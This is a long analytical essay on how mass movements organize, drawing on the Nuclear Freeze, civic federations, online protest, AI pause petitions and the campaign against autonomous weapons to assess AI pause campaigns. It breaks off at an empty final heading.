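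Unions were the hardest to win over. American labor leaders had mostly supported the Cold War, and some union members built weapons. In 1982 the AFL-CIO refused to endorse California's freeze referendum, arguing that the Senate should ratify SALT II first. It endorsed a freeze in October 1983, and 25 national unions also supported one. Wittner counts these endorsements but does not say how much money or staff came with them.

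### June 12, 1982

Three events in the spring of 1982 widened the audience for the New York rally. The New Yorker writer Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, a widely read account of what a nuclear war would do. In March, Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy announced a freeze resolution in Congress. In April, Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official, organized Ground Zero Week, with talks, films and vigils in 650 communities.

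On June 12, 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, marchers converged on Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Estimates of the crowd run from about 750,000 to a million. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

The rally supports the claim that large protests grow out of existing organizations, but less strongly than the long list of endorsements suggests. The bishops had not yet debated their draft letter, and the AFL-CIO's support was more than a year away, so neither can explain the crowd. The peace groups, local churches and town campaigns had already been at work for two years, but head counts do not distinguish people who came with a church group from people who came on their own because reading Schell had frightened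 them. Some of the bigger institutions may have joined because the crowds had shown that the issue was popular and safe.

The role of churches is clearer in the Netherlands. Dutch churches founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) in 1966. From 1977 it campaigned for the removal of nuclear weapons, starting with those on Dutch soil, and built hundreds of local groups, many of them in parishes. These groups helped turn out about 400,000 people for a march in Amsterdam in November 1981 and about 550,000 for one in The Hague in October 1983. The Hague march drew nearly 4% of the Dutch population, while the New York rally drew less than half a percent of Americans. Dutch marchers had a far shorter journey and faced a decision about missiles in their own country. Even so, the IKV did not have to persuade the churches to adopt its issue, because they had founded the organization.

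### Referendums and the House vote

In the fall of 1982, freeze questions were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. These places held about a third of the American electorate. All of the ten states except Arizona voted in favor, and the freeze lost in only three of the localities. More than 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favor.

California was much closer, at 52% to 48%. The Seiditas' effort had grown to 84 groups by August 1981, and volunteers gathered more than 750,000 names at parties, on beaches and outside public buildings. The businessman Harold Willens then funded the campaign and ran it from Los Angeles, spending about $2 million on advertising. Some activists resented this. One complained that the money had done nothing to build local networks that could produce 100 letters to Congress at short notice. The advertisements may well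 have been necessary to win such a close vote, but they left little organization in place afterward.

Congress took up the freeze before the campaigners were ready. They had planned to spend several years on local work before approaching politicians, but once members of both houses had introduced resolutions, the campaigners felt they had to support them. Amendments weakened the text, and in May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding resolution asking the US and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. In the week after the vote, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that November.

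Forsberg had designed a demand that almost anyone could accept, which was also its weakness, because congressmen could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile without much embarrassment. All the main Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the freeze in 1984, but the nominee, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue of the election.

### Why the movement faded

Public support for a freeze was still strong when the campaign ran into several problems at about the same time. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

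In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that critics called "Star Wars". He could now say that he too wanted to free people from the fear of nuclear war, but without relying on trust in the Soviets. Some of his allies had urged such a programme partly to undercut the freeze. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. Journalists lost interest in the freeze after 1983, and Reagan easily won reelection in 1984.

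Maar argues that the campaign's success weakened it, because it grew so fast and so broad that politicians could borrow its slogan and ignore its substance. *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a reference entry, also blames poor coordination with the European peace movement. Cortright, who directed the peace group SANE in those years, thinks historians exaggerate the decline. SANE's membership kept rising after 1984, and lobbyists helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. An unnamed campaigner interviewed by WGBH similarly insisted that people were still discussing arms control in churches after the television cameras had left.

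These accounts are compatible, because a national campaign that depends on other organizations' members can shrink quickly when those organizations return to their usual work, even as its most committed people carry on. In 1987 the Freeze merged with SANE to form the group now called Peace Action.

### Did the Freeze change Reagan's policy?

Reagan never negotiated a freeze, so the campaign didn't achieve its goal while he was president. People disagree about whether it pushed him towards the arms agreements of his second term.

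The Freeze worried Reagan's staff. David Gergen, his communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who worked against it. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he suggested to his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

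There is good evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said. James Cicconi, a White House aide, advised adopting the language of the freeze to "win the propaganda battle". Because the administration could adopt the language for that purpose alone, the change in language is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Whether the protests changed policy is harder to settle. Some historians, among them Paul Lettow, argue that Reagan had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Others credit his arms build-up. ZNetwork quotes George Bush saying that if Americans had listened to "all those nuclear freezers", they would still have the Cold War. European protest had its own, earlier effect. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's new missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, a State Department official later told a British activist that the idea had come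 from the marchers' banners. But the offer was partly meant to weaken the protests, and many observers thought Reagan expected the Soviets to refuse it.

The major treaties came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner argues that Western peace campaigners also influenced Gorbachev, and quotes him saying so. A Soviet leader had reason to praise Western protesters, but Gorbachev also met them often and suspended Soviet nuclear tests for a time without waiting for the Americans. The movement probably made it politically damaging for Reagan to refuse talks and easier for him to accept them. Treaties on that scale would have been much less likely without Gorbachev.

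### Should AI campaigners copy it?

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks AI activists should follow the Nuclear Freeze's example. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, published in The Nation in September, writes that stopping the companies racing to replace human workers "doesn't require us to reinvent the wheel". He admires the simplicity and ambition of Forsberg's demand, the early votes in districts that Reagan carried, and a coalition that ran from pacifists to retired admirals, with churches at its center. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, reported on December 1 that campaigners for an AI freeze had taken the nuclear one as their model. Rothman meant this as criticism, and cited the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the Nuclear Freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

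Lovely is right about the form of the demand, because "stop building more powerful AI" is as easy to understand as "stop building bombs". People at a union convention or a town meeting could vote on it without knowing how a language model works. Concern about AI also crosses party lines, as concern about nuclear war did.

The Freeze's timeline is more encouraging for AI campaigners than their small crowds suggest. The New York rally took place 26 months after Forsberg published her Call. Irreplaceable was about four months old in December 2026, the same age as the Freeze in August 1980, when Kehler was still collecting signatures. PauseAI is years older, so newness does not explain its small crowds.

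The organizations Forsberg addressed in 1979 had staff, members and decades of practice, and they already wanted to stop the production of nuclear weapons. She only needed them to change their demand. Opposition to the bomb went back to 1945, and Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) mentions a historian who has called it the longest continuous social movement in history. AI campaigners have no comparable movement to draw on. Some established groups did back the October walkout, and Irreplaceable lists the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners, but these groups exist for other purposes.

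The public also knew what a nuclear bomb was. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many had practiced hiding under their school desks. In September 1981, 70% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility. Reagan's officials then frightened people further by talking about winning a nuclear war. Freeze campaigners could therefore start with the remedy, whereas AI campaigners must first explain the danger. When pollsters asked about the freeze itself, about 72% of respondents were in favor, but most Americans in 2026 wanted AI slowed rather than halted.

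Lovely's view of the danger may make this easier. Wiener (2026), in *AI*, introduces him as arguing that the real threat is that AI will replace human labor, not that it will destroy humanity. Unions exist to protect jobs, so if he is right, they have a more direct reason to act on AI than they ever had on missiles. The risk is that they will ask for protection at work but not for a pause.

Forsberg's freeze also differed in being mutual from the start, binding both the United States and the Soviet Union. If campaigners ask Congress to halt only American AI companies, opponents will say that China would carry on, the same kind of objection Forsberg designed her proposal to avoid. An international pause would answer it, but a town meeting has less influence over Beijing than over its own congressman. The Freeze had the same difficulty with Moscow and depended on a Soviet leader who turned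 out to be sympathetic.

Finally, the Freeze waited more than ten years after Forsberg's speech to get what it asked for. By Wittner's account, the two superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying new nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. Peace campaigners could wait that long, provided nobody used the weapons in the meantime, but people who fear the next few generations of AI would get little from a pause that came ten years late.

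## 2000–2026: organizing and mobilizing in movements that recruit online

Nuclear freeze campaigners in the 1980s could take one resolution to churches, town meetings and hundreds of national organizations. AI campaigners in 2026 have fewer organizations with local branches to approach, but they can show a petition to a million strangers in an afternoon. How much that helps depends on what people do after they sign.

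### The decline of local chapters

In 1955 more than two dozen American associations each enrolled at least 1% of the country's adults. Apart from the AFL-CIO, most were fraternal lodges, veterans' groups, and religious and civic bodies. Their members met in local chapters of national federations. Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy* (2003) describes how groups run by professional staff replaced these federations.

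According to Skocpol's lecture *Voice and Inequality*, given a year later, the largest federations had 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, each of which needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders a year. She estimated that 3 to 5% of American adults held such a post in the twenty largest federations in 1955. These people knew how to run meetings and keep accounts, skills useful to any campaign that won them over. Lodges sometimes took up causes outside their own business, as when the Fraternal Order of Eagles campaigned for Social Security.

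Between the 1960s and the 1990s these federations shrank, with blue-collar unions, fraternal groups and women's associations losing the most members. The number of national associations meanwhile rose from about 6,000 to 23,000, but many of the new ones had no members. Others had a mailing list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of people, but few or no chapters.

Skocpol gives several causes. Most of the old federations shut out black people and separated men from women, which put off younger Americans after the 1960s. More women had paid jobs and less time for meetings. The Vietnam War divided educated young men from older veterans. Congress was passing more laws, which made expert staff in Washington more useful, and foundation grants and direct mail could pay for them without members' dues. Prominent people left early. Until 1960, at least four-fifths of Massachusetts state senators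 listed a lodge, veterans' group or similar body among their affiliations, but after 1965 they stopped.

A pause campaign that wins the support of one of the newer groups gains a logo, a lobbyist and an email list, but not members who meet in person and know one another. This may partly explain why the October walkout drew so few people to OpenAI's office despite its long list of backers.

The decline of the federations can't be the whole explanation, because it was well under way by 1980 and the Freeze still found plenty of organizations to enlist. Many were churches and professional bodies, and Skocpol's figures show that elite professional societies lost far fewer members than unions or lodges. She also gives examples of federations that grew: the National Education Association, which is a teachers' union, and three conservative groups, the National Rifle Association, the Christian Coalition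 and the National Right to Life Committee. Since concern about AI crosses party lines, pause campaigners could also look for partners on the right.

### Crowds without members

The political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg explained in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012) how people come to protest without joining an organization. They answered Olson's problem of people leaving the work to others by arguing that telling friends your own story online is rewarding in itself and takes almost no effort. If a message is loose enough for people to make it their own, as Occupy Wall Street's "We are the 99 percent" was in 2011, they will pass it along without any organization persuading them to. Bennett and Segerberg called this connective action.

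"The Logic of Connective Action" argued that organizations still had a role. One of its cases was Put People First, a London march before the 2009 G20 summit. More than 160 organizations, including charities and trade unions, sponsored the march, and about 35,000 people came. The sponsors stayed in the background, and the march's website invited visitors to send the G20 a message in their own words. In other cases, such as Occupy, participants coordinated mostly among themselves and kept established organizations at a distance.

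A crowd recruited online may have trouble deciding what to do next. Zeynep Tufekci, in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), compares the civil rights movement with the occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013. In Montgomery, 68 black organizations helped get 52,000 leaflets into almost every black home, and the boycotters then ran their car pool for most of a year. Organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent six months on buses, toilets, first-aid stations and a $16,000 sound system, which unions paid for. Tufekci calls the benefits of such work "network internalities". People who have settled many small matters together learn to trust each other, delegate and make decisions.

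The Gezi protest grew from a few tents to a nationwide movement within days, which left protesters no time to choose leaders or agree on how to make decisions. KONDA, a Turkish polling firm, found that only 21% had ties to a political party or NGO, and that 93% said they had come as ordinary citizens. When the government wanted to negotiate, the protesters had no recognized leaders to send, so the government picked the delegates. It offered a national vote on the park's future. Protesters debated the offer for about nine hours in groups of several hundred but had no way to reach a binding decision. Some began taking down their tents while others stayed, and police soon cleared the park. Tufekci calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze".

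Tufekci's comparison is persuasive about decision-making but less so about results. A better organized protest might have accepted the vote, or the police might have cleared the park anyway. The protesters did save the park, at least for a time, while the Montgomery boycott ended only after a court ruling. Tufekci also credits online networks with practical achievements. During clashes in Cairo, four young Egyptians used phones and computers to keep field hospitals supplied, and once raised more than $40,000 in under five hours. In *‘Twitter and Tear Gas’ Looks at How Protest Is Fueled and Crushed*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) points out that she also counts changing the public conversation as a real capacity, as Occupy did on inequality.

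AI pause groups have not yet reached the problem Tufekci describes. Pause AI UK gained sign-ups in September as fast as a movement like Gezi or Occupy might grow, but it has not filled a park with protesters.

### The Women's March and the school climate strikes

The Women's March is the best evidence that a huge protest can begin without organizations bringing in their members. On the night Donald Trump was elected in November 2016, Teresa Shook, a retired lawyer in Hawaii, created a Facebook event for a march on Washington. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman estimated that between 3.3 and 5.2 million people marched across the United States on January 21, 2017, the day after the inauguration.

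Existing organizations did much of the work of preparing the march. Experienced activists took over the planning, Planned Parenthood became the leading sponsor, and hundreds of other groups signed on as partners. But they joined after thousands of people had already said they would attend. Montgomery's ministers had joined the bus boycott in much the same way. The march's national leaders later quarrelled and later crowds were smaller, though many marchers went on to form local political groups.

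The school climate strikes began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, aged 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament. Organizers counted more than a million strikers on one day in March 2019 and about four million on September 20. Environmental groups such as 350.org and Greenpeace supported the September strike, and New York City excused its pupils from class to attend.

The strikers also had their schools, which brought hundreds of people of the same age together every weekday, and they didn't need a head teacher's endorsement. Students had similarly spread the sit-ins through black colleges in 1960, sometimes against the wishes of the college. A school or college can therefore work as a mobilizing structure without adopting the issue, provided its members can talk to each other. Pause campaigners could likewise recruit in a workplace or on a campus without first winning over whoever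 runs it.

Both cases also support a rival explanation for the small AI protests, that too few people are alarmed enough to march. Millions of Americans were upset about Trump's election, and a Facebook event with a date was enough to get many of them to march. Pause groups have the same technology and have drawn a thousand people at most. They also have no inauguration day to organize around, and people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may feel much less strongly than the marchers did in 2017.

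### What Hahrie Han's active chapters did

A large first crowd is of limited use to a campaign that needs people to come back. Mobilizing gets people who already agree to take a single action, such as signing a petition or marching, while organizing develops people into leaders who recruit others and stay active. The political scientist Hahrie Han studied both in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014).

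Over two years, Han compared six pairs of local chapters from two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue, in similar communities and with similar people, but one was much better at getting members involved. She told Good Authority, a political science site, that she wanted to separate the effects of what a chapter does from the effects of circumstances outside its control.

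*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups* quotes Han's findings at length. All three active environmental chapters held happy hours, dinners or bike rides with a political purpose, and none of the three inactive chapters did. At one evening of phone calls that Han observed, volunteers spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks, and one who finished early stayed to keep his friends company. The inactive chapters relied more on tasks people could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter or researching a policy report.

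Active chapters also let volunteers plan events and make decisions. A woman in an inactive chapter, whom Han calls Penny, said that the staff member gives activists tasks and "tells them what to do so that it's easy for them". Two of the active chapters put volunteers into teams with a clear goal and an end date. All the chapters also had standing committees, where a volunteer could languish for months or years.

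The active chapters did plenty of mobilizing too. In *How Do Effective Associations Spur Citizen Engagement?*, Han compares an effective association to a net and an engine. It reaches as many people as it can online, then invests time in the few who might become leaders. This can work on a large scale, as it did in Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, though that campaign had a presidential candidate's budget and a fixed election day. Han and Elizabeth McKenna count 30,000 volunteers who led 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million people.

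Han's evidence for these differences is weak in places. She compared only three chapters with three others, and her list of activities covers only what chapter leaders mentioned in interviews. She disguised the associations' names, so other researchers cannot easily check her findings. Low participation may also have caused some of the differences rather than resulted from them, since Han notes that the inactive chapters skipped social events partly because too few people would have come.

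Her experiments provide stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. In one, new members who received a special welcome message were more than twice as likely to take part in a later activity. A pause group could easily do the same at almost no cost. But a welcome message involves much less than a year of training, so the result supports the value of personal attention, not her whole account of how leaders develop.

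### Jane McAlevey's majority test

Jane McAlevey, a union organizer and scholar, was more critical of mobilizing than Han was. In an extract from her book *No Shortcuts* (2016), reprinted in the Agricultural Justice Project's *Advocacy, Mobilizing, & Organizing*, she distinguishes between advocacy, mobilizing and organizing. In advocacy, lawyers, researchers and pollsters fight on behalf of people who take no real part. McAlevey thought this could get seat belts into cars but could not seriously challenge powerful interests. Mobilizing brings out more people, but too often they are the same committed activists each time, directed by paid staff. Organizing brings in people who do not consider themselves activists and gives them a say in the strategy.

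McAlevey used what she called a structure test to find out whether organizing had worked. Organizers start with a group of known size, such as a hospital's staff, and identify the workers the others trust most. Those workers then ask everyone to do something public and a little risky, such as signing a petition that the chief executive will see. Each test is riskier than the last. McAlevey told The Nation that she wanted 75 to 80% support before a vote on forming a union, because the employer's campaign would wear it down, and 90% or more before a strike. The Los Angeles teachers' union used a series of these tests, according to Portside, and went on strike in 2019.

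A structure test is informative because the organizers know who could have signed. If 400 of a hospital's 500 nurses sign a petition, the organizers know which 100 did not and can visit them next. An open online petition gives organizers a total but no list of the people who have not signed.

McAlevey goes too far when she argues that mobilizing cannot win the hardest fights. New York and California both passed laws for a $15 minimum wage in 2016, after the Fight for $15 had campaigned for one. She called that campaign "pretend power" because its strikes might involve a single fast-food worker surrounded by clergy and activists. Marches, like those strikes, don't need a majority to take part.

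Her test would still be useful for any union or church that endorses an AI pause. Suppose a union branch asks its 500 members to sign a public petition for a pause, and 30 do. The leaders' endorsement would be genuine, but a campaign could not count on the branch to send a busload of people to a protest.

### What AI campaigns ask of the people who sign

The best-known AI petitions have come from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

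ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States, also wants superintelligence banned, and gives supporters tools for writing to their legislators. The fourth campaign grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On the book's website, people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence, but the march will happen only if 100,000 people pledge.

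| Campaign | Latest known count | Next step for the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 signatures | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 134,015 signatures (mid-2026) | Share posts about the statement |
| ControlAI's writing tools | More than 195,000 messages to elected officials | Join a local chapter |
| March pledge | 1,056 pledges (May 2026) | Wait for 100,000 pledges |

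The 2023 letter made news around the world, and its signers included Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The AI companies did not pause. The letter's demands were for companies and governments to carry out, so an ordinary signer had nothing further to do.

The 2025 statement passed 15,000 signatures on its launch day, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The figure in the table comes from the institute's list of its open letters. The statement's own site has also shown 71,390, probably an earlier count. The institute's page for supporters, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, has ready-made posts and a template to which an organization can add its logo. An organization that uses the template has publicly endorsed the statement, but nobody has asked its members to do anything. Unions and faith groups have signed a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*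 (2026).

Signature counts may since have grown much larger, judging by a September headline from Scripps News, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). If 1% of a million supporters marched, there would be 10,000 marchers, ten times as many as at PauseAI's biggest reported rally. But human control is a softer demand than a pause, and supporters may live anywhere in the world.

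Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* comes closest to what Bennett and Segerberg described. Video creators with more than 300 million subscribers lead this 2026 campaign for a global slowdown. Its page lists scams, deepfakes, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms their parents did not choose, so people can sign for their own reasons. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

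ControlAI asks for slightly more effort than a signature. Its *Write to your representative* supplies an email for people to copy and send. According to ControlAI, more than 30,000 people had sent over 160,000 messages by the end of 2025, or about five each. Many supporters are therefore willing to act more than once.

The messages have won over few politicians directly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers had brought in 5 to 10 parliamentary supporters. ControlAI reports that about half of the British lawmakers its staff brief go on to support its campaign, and that more than 110 had done so by the end of 2025. In McAlevey's terms, its advocacy has been much better than its mobilizing at collecting lawmakers' names, though passing a ban would be much harder. ControlAI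 has begun to set up local Citizens Chapters, which could give its letter-writers the company that Han's active volunteers had. PauseAI is also trying to turn online sign-ups into local volunteers.

The march pledge requires the most of supporters, who commit to marching if 100,000 people sign up. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains the threshold by saying that small marches "can send the wrong message". People willing to join a crowd of 100,000 may not want to march with thirty others, and the pledge lets them commit without that risk. If the count reaches 100,000, organizers aim to give at least a month's notice. Until then, pledgers only have to wait, although MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also encourages supporters to contact their representatives and subscribe to its newsletter.

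By May 2026 the pledge had reached about 1% of its target, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates. The wording may be part of the trouble. One commenter on the launch post, *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don't Build It” March*, had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but suspected that its certainty about human extinction would put off others who oppose building superintelligence. Another commenter noted in February 2026 that the march did not seem to be a joint effort with other campaign groups. Under the pledge's terms, supporters also stay at home until the threshold is met, although the 1,056 people who had pledged by May would match the largest AI pause rally on record if they all turned up in Washington.

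## 2009–2026: how established NGOs took up autonomous weapons

Online petitions and march pledges recruit supporters one at a time. A campaign can also grow by persuading established organizations to take up its demand, a process called issue adoption. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, grew this way. Large nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) ignored the issue for years and then took it up within months. By 2026 they had helped bring it before the UN General Assembly four years in a row, but they had drawn very few people to street protests.

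### How gatekeeper organizations choose issues

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examined why activists campaign against some weapons and not others. She noted that activists had won several bans since the early 1990s but had overlooked at least as many comparable weapons. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which many governments had agreed to ban, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which the leading arms control groups had not taken up. The harm a weapon had done could not explain the difference. Landmines had maimed people for decades, but governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

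Carpenter argued that a few well-connected organizations largely decide which issues get a campaign. When one of these gatekeepers adopts an issue, it leads others to do the same. In arms control, the gatekeepers included Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They have researchers, access to diplomats and the trust of donors, so smaller groups take less risk by following them. If they turn an issue down, smaller groups may conclude that it is hopeless. Carpenter summarized the argument in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (2011), writing that "it matters which organizations take up the issue".

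For her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter drew on surveys, focus groups and the websites of advocacy networks. The focus groups consisted of people who work in human security, the field concerned with dangers to people rather than to states, such as war and disease. According to *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), an article she wrote with colleagues, participants named five sets of factors that influence which issues an organization selects:

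- the people proposing the issue
- the organization considering it
- the wider political situation
- the issue itself
- relations among the organizations in the network

When participants judged particular issues, they talked much more consistently about the issue itself and about relations within the network. An NGO might therefore agree that a problem is serious but decline to work on it because a partner is already working on it or because nobody it respects has shown interest.

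How officials describe their choices in a focus group may differ from how they make them. But NGO staff would presumably like to be seen as choosing issues on merit, so the fact that they talked so much about one another suggests that these relationships influenced their choices.

### A test for issue adoption

A campaigner can turn these factors into six questions, treating the harm and the remedy separately:

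1. Harm: can the organization show who is being hurt, or will be, and who is responsible?
2. Remedy: is there a specific demand, and does someone have the power to grant it?
3. Fit: does the issue belong with the organization's existing work, and will its staff, donors and members accept it?
4. Messenger: do the people proposing the issue know the subject, and does the organization trust them?
5. Network: do the organization's partners support the issue, and has a gatekeeper adopted it?
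6. Timing: have events, public opinion or sympathetic governments created an opening?

An issue does not need good answers to all six questions. The focus groups suggest that harm, remedy and network matter most, but that evidence comes from international organizations run by professional staff. Unions and churches answer to their members, so fit probably matters more to them.

### Four academics and a report

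In September 2009, four academics from robotics, physics and philosophy founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* dates the group's warnings to 2004 and notes that other advocates had virtually ignored its calls for a ban.

The committee's proposal did badly on most of the six questions. No fully autonomous weapon was known to have killed anyone, and the idea sounded like science fiction. The remedy was broad, since the committee also wanted limits on remote-controlled weapons and a ban on robot weapons in space. Its members were experts, but they came from outside the NGOs that had won earlier bans. Those NGOs were busy with cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives). Governments had signed a treaty against them in December 2008, and campaigners were trying to get more countries to join.

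In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. *Losing Humanity* argued that a machine could not do either reliably, and that it would be hard to hold a commander or programmer responsible for a machine's unlawful killings. It called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. The report turned an unfamiliar worry about robots into the kind of legal problem that Human Rights Watch's arms researchers already worked on.

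World Politics Review describes the report as the turning point. In April 2013 a group of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots outside Parliament in London. One of its founders was IKV Pax Christi, the successor to the Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, which had helped draw large crowds of marchers to Amsterdam and The Hague in the 1980s. That spring a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, urged countries to declare moratoria on lethal robots until they had agreed on rules. In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

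These events fit Carpenter's theory well. In 2011 she had picked autonomous weapons as an example of a neglected issue, before a gatekeeper adopted it. But this is a single case, and Human Rights Watch was not the first NGO to act. Article 36, a small British group, had called for a ban earlier in 2012.

### What changed the gatekeepers' minds

Autonomous weapons still had no known victims in 2012, so new evidence of harm cannot explain why established NGOs took up the issue. Timing partly explains it. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen had made remote killing a public controversy, and people who had seen drones on the news could easily imagine one that chose its own targets. The cluster munition treaty had also taken effect in 2010, which left experienced campaigners freer to take on a new issue.

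These campaigners connected the academics to the NGOs. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash had helped lead the campaign against cluster munitions before they founded Article 36. Carpenter wrote in *Networks in Arms* that the group had placed itself between the single-weapon campaigns and the wider human security network, and she expected it to start campaigns on neglected weapons. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, also took up autonomous weapons. So did Steve Goose and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, both veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Wareham became the new campaign's first coordinator.

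Perhaps a few dozen professionals adopted the issue and persuaded their organizations to do the same. If so, a pause campaigner should look for a programme director who has just finished one campaign and wants another, even at a middling organization. The evidence cannot distinguish this explanation from Carpenter's, because several of these people worked for the gatekeepers. The community is still close-knit. In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, Fruet (2026) describes two months in which the community followed meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and a range of arms issues in New York.

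The veterans also brought a method, which was to ask only for a ban, build a coalition that any sympathetic NGO could join, publish research in time for diplomats' meetings, and work closely with small and medium-sized countries willing to propose a treaty. The landmine campaign had relied heavily on testimony from people who had lost limbs, but the killer robots campaign had no survivors, so it relied on lawyers and roboticists. It could also cite the prohibition of blinding lasers as proof that governments sometimes ban weapons in advance.

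### Majorities in New York and a veto in Geneva

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown to more than 250 member organizations in about 70 countries. Most governments support its general aim. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The committee passed another in 2024 by 161 to 3 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). Stop Killer Robots counted 156 votes in favor in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

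The resolutions are not binding, and some of the countries developing the weapons have withheld support. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 text, and China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine were among those that abstained. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the countries that opposed it or abstained had invested heavily in military AI.

The CCW can produce binding rules, but it works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the campaign's best chance so far to start treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. The 98 include countries that were only open to negotiating, according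 to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), so firm support was probably lower. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the draft changed on the last night of the talks. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, the draft plan was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes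 for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks were private, but other reports of the outcome agree with his.

An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide its legal status afterward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

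Supporters of a ban can seek a treaty outside the CCW, as earlier campaigners did. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes the landmine and cluster munition bans partly to a decision to leave that forum and negotiate separate treaties, an effort led by small and medium-sized countries. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so Russia and the United States could stay out, but it could still make the weapons harder to defend in public.

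### A coalition without crowds

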